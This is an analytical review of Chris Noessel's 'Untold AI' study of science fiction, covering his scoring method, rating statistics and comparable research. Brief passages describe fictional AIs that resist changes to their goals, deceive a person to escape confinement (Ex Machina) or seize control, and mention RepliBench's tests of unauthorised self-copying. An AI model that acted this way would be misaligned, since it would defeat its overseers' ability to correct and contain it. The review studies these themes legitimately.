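A film with six matched takeaways, no myths and a rating of 80% scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. One myth would reduce this to (6 − 5) × 0.8 = 0.8. When a film's points total is negative, the rule wrongly ranks it lower for having better reviews. A film with three matched takeaways and one myth has −2 points, so it scores −1.8 if 90% of its reviews are positive and −0.6 if 30% are. This can't affect the top ten if their scores are positive.

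| Rank | Show | What Noessel credits it with showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Person of Interest* | AI that resists changes to its goals, misuse by evil people, economic coercion, mind crimes |
| 2 | *Alien* | A company using AI for evil ends, with no regard for the crew's welfare |
| 3 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Fixed goals, AIs that balance each other, problems that people could not solve |
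| 4 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A useful team member turning violent when people don't figure in its goals |
| 5 | *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* | AI diminishing people, and power for whoever controls the algorithms |
| 6 | *Ex Machina* | A confined AI deceiving a person into releasing it |
| 7 | *Electric Dreams*, "Autofac" | A system pursuing its goal in a way that nobody wanted |
| 8 | *The Terminator* | The need for an off switch and for human welfare among an AI's goals |
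| 9 | *Metropolis* | The rich using AI against the poor, and AI that deceives people |
| 10 | *Prometheus* | AI as a tool for evil, and people as immaterial to its goals |

*Person of Interest* won by a wide margin. Noessel was impressed that the series ran for five years without resorting to a myth, despite many chances to go wrong. But the scoring rule adds up points without adjusting for length, so a series with hundreds of scenes about AI has an advantage over a two-hour film.

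*The Terminator* is the surprise, because Noessel names its series as the exception that still tells the "AI is evil" story, which is on the Future of Life Institute's list of myths. The film should therefore have lost five points. It would then have needed nine matched takeaways to tie with an equally well-reviewed film that had four matches and no myths.

Noessel doesn't explain the result, beyond a joke about how little nuance AI had on screen in 1984. The film may have had enough matches to offset the penalty, but he credits it with only two lessons, so it seems more likely that he never applied the penalty. Both lessons are about safeguards missing from the story. If a missing safeguard counts as a lesson, then almost any film about a murderous machine, including *Demon Seed*, teaches good safety practice.

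The Tomatometer adds other problems. Longreads calls it "nuance-flattening" because a film that every critic mildly likes scores higher than one that most critics love and a few dislike. Rotten Tomatoes often ranks films from different decades by a score adjusted for the number of reviews, the year of release and the scores of other films from the same period. Noessel used the unadjusted score for shows released up to 90 years apart.

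### Ratings by takeaway

Noessel also calculated the average Tomatometer rating of the shows with each takeaway, as a tip for writers and producers. The averages in *Untold AI*'s post on ratings range from 96% for "AI will not be able to fool us" to 21% for "AI will be replicable". The list has 34 entries because it omits "AI will make privacy impossible". Noessel said a low rank didn't make an idea dumb, but he warned writers using low-ranked ideas that the odds of success were against them.

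Spontaneous sentience is near the bottom with 42%, though the ten rated shows actually average 43%. It is the only takeaway for which Noessel printed every rating. The ratings range from 13% for *Stealth* to 75% for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Two other shows had no rating, and he sensibly left them out instead of counting them as zero. We can conclude from ten shows that critics disliked most of the films in which this happened, but not that they disliked them for this reason, since *Superman III* and *Stealth* could have failed for many others.

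The 96% at the top means much less. "AI will not be able to fool us" is the rarest takeaway in the survey, so the figure comes from two shows at most. If it comes from two, a third with a rating of 40% would lower the average to 77%. Adding the same show to the ten with spontaneous sentience would leave their average at 43%. This is why small groups often have extreme averages. Noessel pointed out in *Untold AI*'s post on geography that the best- and worst-rated countries had one film each and would probably have drifted toward the middle if they had made more, but he didn't repeat the warning when he ranked the takeaways.

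Noessel acknowledged that *Black Mirror* distorts the list further, because all eight of its episodes share the series' high overall rating. This probably helps explain the 95% for mind crimes, a theme he associates with the show.

Film-makers who chose takeaways by rating alone would also go against the rest of the study. The highest-rated takeaway is one that Noessel wants them to abandon. Two that reflect central concerns of AI safety researchers are near the bottom: that AI will resist changes to its goals (53%) and that it will interpret instructions in surprising ways (52%). The overall pattern is more favorable to him, since the 11 pure fiction takeaways average about 58%, compared with 71% for the other 23. But this comparison gives a takeaway from one or two shows as much weight as one from dozens, and removing the one takeaway rated 21% narrows the gap from 13 points to nine.

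## How the study has been used and how it stands in 2026

By July 2018 the study ran to 11 posts and about 17,000 words, which Noessel thought was a lot to keep in mind. He made the poster to show all of it at once, with columns for the shows, takeaways, imperatives and manifestos. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, colored lines connect each show to its takeaways, the takeaways to the matching imperatives, and the imperatives to the manifestos that contain them. This makes the poster better than the posts for checking an individual match, if the reader can follow the lines. Noessel admitted that this was hard except at very high resolution, and offered large prints for people who wanted to trace the lines with a finger. He wanted to make an interactive version, but needed more money, time or programming skill.

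Sebastian Sadowski, an independent designer of interfaces and data visualizations, then emailed to ask if he could produce a visualization of his own. He said he often checks Noessel's blog for ideas when he starts a project. Noessel published an interview with him and announced that the visualization would appear the next day.

Noessel also turned the study into talks. He recorded one for the Media, Arts and Design conference in June 2020, and in 2023 he was on the program of UXLX, a conference for user-experience designers. The UXLX announcement listed the same three topics as in 2018: which on-screen AI fits the science, which is pure fiction, and which stories are missing.

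### The follow-up work

Noessel devoted his blog to AI in 2019, and the main result was *Gendered AI*. This time he counted characters instead of shows. In a post about who controls the AIs, he left out those he considered free-willed, such as BB-8, and those that must obey people in general. Among the rest, male masters outnumbered female ones 12 to 1, according to Sci-fi Interfaces. Hollywood has about two male actors for every female one, so Noessel concluded that casting alone could not explain the gap.

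He is probably right, because the gap is too wide for a few doubtful cases to close. But he counted the AIs that have a master, not the masters themselves. His list of five female masters includes Skynet twice in the same human form, once for each of two robots it commands. A male villain with several robots would also be counted several times.

In another post that year, Noessel argued that the comedy *Idiocracy* is secretly about super AI. Its heroes are two people of ordinary intelligence who wake up in a future where everyone else is extremely stupid. They easily get money out of people, talk their way out of prison and end up ruling the world. Noessel matched these events to dangers Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*, including economic control, social manipulation and the difficulty of confining a superintelligence.

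This reading is entertaining and explains the dangers well. It also shows how flexible Noessel's idea of a match could be, since the two "super AIs" are human beings. Someone who read films this inventively could find many of the untold imperatives in those Noessel had already surveyed.

### Traces in later research

The study has had little visible influence on academic work. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked a question very close to Noessel's, and Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, examined the premise behind it, but neither paper cites him. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, cite his earlier book with Nathan Shedroff on science fiction interfaces rather than *Untold AI*. They take from it four ways science fiction influences designers and researchers: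 it inspires them, sets expectations, creates a social context and describes new paradigms.

Noessel's best-documented link to later research is his place on the advisory board of AI Policy Futures. Arizona State University and the think tank New America launched the project in November 2018 to find new stories about AI that would help policymakers. New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018) lists him among six members of the board. The organisers complained, much as he had, that stories about AI kept recycling old hopes and fears and weren't keeping up with the technology. They planned to classify the AI in science fiction books, films and games, hold a workshop, and publish new stories and essays.

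Ed Finn, who co-directed the project, and Andrew Hudson, one of its press contacts, later wrote a paper with Ruth Wylie on what science fiction can contribute to AI policy. It drew on an analysis of almost 100 recent works, expert interviews and a workshop. Like Noessel, they found a gap between familiar stories about killer robots and the questions that policymakers would soon face. Noessel was advising the project, so their agreement supports his finding less than agreement from strangers would. They also may not have got the idea from him, since complaints about the Terminator were common well before 2018.

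### How similar studies compare

Another member of the advisory board, Kanta Dihal, had been working with Stephen Cave on a broader survey, which they published in 2019. It covered 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, and they arranged their findings in four pairs of hopes and fears. People hope for immortality but fear losing their humanity, and hope for a life of ease but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that AI will gratify their desires but fear becoming alienated from each other, and hope to dominate others but fear that the machines will rise up.

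Most of these have a counterpart among Noessel's takeaways. Ease corresponds to useful servants, his most common takeaway, and the uprising corresponds to AI that seeks to subjugate people, which ranks third. But Cave and Dihal treat immortality as one of the basic hopes for AI, while Noessel dismissed stories about people copying themselves to escape death as pure fiction. The studies differ on this because Cave and Dihal wanted to know what people hope for and fear, and Noessel wanted to know which stories correspond to researchers' recommendations.

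Osawa and colleagues worked more systematically than Noessel. They recruited seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers, who helped them choose 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. The team then scored the AIs for nine characteristics, including friendliness, consciousness, ability to learn and resemblance to a human body. Two experts did the scoring on a five-step scale, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

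$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Japanese team got 0.86, which is high. Correcting for chance would be especially important for a list like Noessel's, where most tags are rare. If two people each give a tag to 6 of 120 shows, but only 3 of those shows are the same, they agree on 95% of the shows, mostly because both left the tag off. Kappa is only 0.47.

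The team sorted the AIs into four types with a statistical method that groups similar cases:

- **Human** AIs (46 of the 115) look and talk like people. Astro Boy is an example.
- **Buddy** AIs (26) are conscious but have the form of a tool or vehicle, such as HAL.
- **Infrastructure** AIs (25) run networks or facilities, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films.
- **Machine** AIs (18) are inflexible devices with little language or ability to learn.

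Human-like AIs were the largest group, at 40%, which supports Noessel's observation that writers mostly create AIs that are people with a few differences. The support is stronger than that share suggests, because the experts looked for variety and chose the original when several AIs were alike. This removed many of the imitations.

The results differ on tone. Noessel's shows averaged slightly below neutral, but the average friendliness of the four Japanese groups ranges from 0.56 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly because the two studies measured different things, since a story with a friendly AI can still be pessimistic about the technology. Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, so the higher scores could also mean that novelists need mechanical villains less than film-makers do.

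Both samples also lean heavily towards their compilers' own countries. Japan supplied 55 of the 115 AIs in the Japanese study, slightly more than the United States, and about 86% of Noessel's shows had an American production company.

One of the Japanese examples, Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, also fills a gap in Noessel's list. It is set in a world where superintelligent systems run much of society. According to Osawa and colleagues, the question of who is responsible for such a system's decisions is central to the novel. That question is close to the imperative to create liability law, which Noessel listed as untold. *Beatless* became an animated television series in 2018, just too late for Noessel's survey, which ended with 2017 releases. Osawa and colleagues call it a key story for future AI design, but Hase is one of the co-authors, so their praise isn't independent.

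Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics in summer 2020 instead of analysing stories. They asked the academics, who came from fields including computing, literature, education and ethics, which stories about AI were dominant and which were missing. The academics described two extremes, stories in which AI threatens people's jobs or existence and stories in which it is a "silver bullet" for every problem. They wanted more realistic stories in between, about subjects such as gardening, cleaning, care for the elderly, climate change, friendship and racial discrimination.

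The academics agree with Noessel that the familiar stories lack realistic detail and that a fair distribution of AI's benefits gets too little attention. But the two lists conflict on bias and jobs. Noessel counted bias as a subject that fiction covers, while the academics mentioned it among the missing stories. He listed disrupted labor markets as untold, while they considered robots taking jobs a familiar story. The conflict over jobs is smaller than it looks, because Noessel found a lack of stories about managing the consequences, which a film about robots replacing workers can leave out.

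The academics were talking about news and corporate marketing as well as fiction, and Chubb and her colleagues make clear that they studied opinions about stories, not the stories themselves. Noessel's method is better for finding out whether films contain a theme, but theirs is better for learning what specialists want from stories, because it doesn't depend on one person's reading of nine documents.

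Noessel blamed the gaps mainly on the demands of film and a lack of knowledge about AI. Chubb and colleagues put more weight on power. They argued that technology companies and the media profit from dramatic stories, and that the people who tell those stories come from a narrow part of society. On this view, different people would need to tell the stories, because better-informed audiences would not be enough.

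### Whether fiction shapes expectations

Noessel argues for new stories on the premise that films shape what the public expects of AI. Researchers disagree about this. Some find that negative portrayals strongly and directly affect public opinion. Others, such as the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, who studied British attitudes to biotechnology, find that most people can distinguish films from forecasts. A Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effect is complex and depends heavily on context.

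Vicsek and Pinter provide more detailed evidence from interviews with 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely it was, and separately asked what the student expected to happen. This let them distinguish between fiction's effect on what people can picture and its effect on what they believe.

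Science fiction strongly affected what the students imagined. Fifty of the 60 brought it up without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had referred to it themselves. Many described a bad future easily, often using *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as shorthand, and some had never seen the films they cited. Their accounts of good futures were short and vague, and mostly described a more convenient present, such as one where robots wash the dishes.

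The effect on expectations was much weaker. Most of the students thought films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and those who considered the worst outcomes possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

This partly supports Noessel's premise. People get much of their material for thinking about AI from films, but they don't simply expect what films show. The interviews also led Vicsek and Pinter to suggest a danger Noessel didn't discuss, that people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like the plot of a film. If so, even an accurate film about a dangerous AI could make the danger seem less credible.

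The Budapest study is small, and students in one city don't represent the public. Interviews also can't show that films caused the students' ideas, or that those ideas affect how people vote, which was part of Noessel's argument. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) suggests that apocalyptic stories may reduce confidence in useful AI, but the Budapest interviews suggest that many viewers are more skeptical of such stories than this would imply.

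The interviews also support the objection to counting every title equally. Most of the students could name only one or two works, and the same few kept coming up. One said that four out of five robot films were about machines taking control, although the average tone in Noessel's survey was close to neutral. The films people remember are evidently much darker than films about AI as a whole. A few new films about explainable AI or fair criminal justice might therefore have little effect on public expectations unless one of them became as famous as *The Terminator*.

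Proposals for what the new stories should be like also differ. Noessel wanted more accurate stories, while Chubb and colleagues wanted more realistic ones from a wider range of people. Vicsek and Pinter want detailed visions of a better society, because their students had plenty of warnings but little to hope for. They recommend "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that would lead to it.

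Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's work on the future, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. The institute has since run a competition for short stories set in a plausible and positive 2045. This is close to what Noessel hoped somebody would do, although the stories are for the page rather than the screen.

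### What has changed since 2018

People now draw their ideas about AI from using it as well as from films. In the first round of interviews in Budapest, many students had used no AI beyond assistants such as Siri, and fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar systems and relied more on their own experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Managing the effects on jobs is one of Noessel's untold imperatives, so people were starting to worry about a subject that science fiction had neglected.

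The students had also changed their minds about AI and creativity. In 2021–22 they often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. By 2024–25 few still thought so, and some worried that AI was already taking over creative work. None of Noessel's 35 takeaways is about AI making art.

Noessel set aside stories about AI as citizens because he thought general AI was a long way off. That reason is much weaker in 2026. A single AI model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions, which is too wide a range for what Noessel called narrow AI. Many specialists still thought much as he did two years after his study. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most of the interviewees described AI as narrow, and almost all said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality.

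Some researchers now study the moral status of AI. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic started a research program on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems might have interests that people should consider. Citizenship is a separate question, since an AI could deserve protection from suffering without having a right to vote. But Noessel's rule required only that a takeaway and an imperative be related, and by that standard both of his citizenship takeaways now have a counterpart in research.

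The same goes for the takeaway that AI can be copied. Noessel considered this danger secondary, but in 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI would need to copy itself without permission. These abilities include getting money and computing power, copying itself to other machines and continuing to run there.

Removing these three takeaways from the pure fiction list would leave eight of the 11 he printed. His objections to most of those eight are stronger because they don't depend on how soon general AI arrives. For example, his objection to the idea that spilled champagne could make a computer sentient is as strong in 2026 as it was in 2018.
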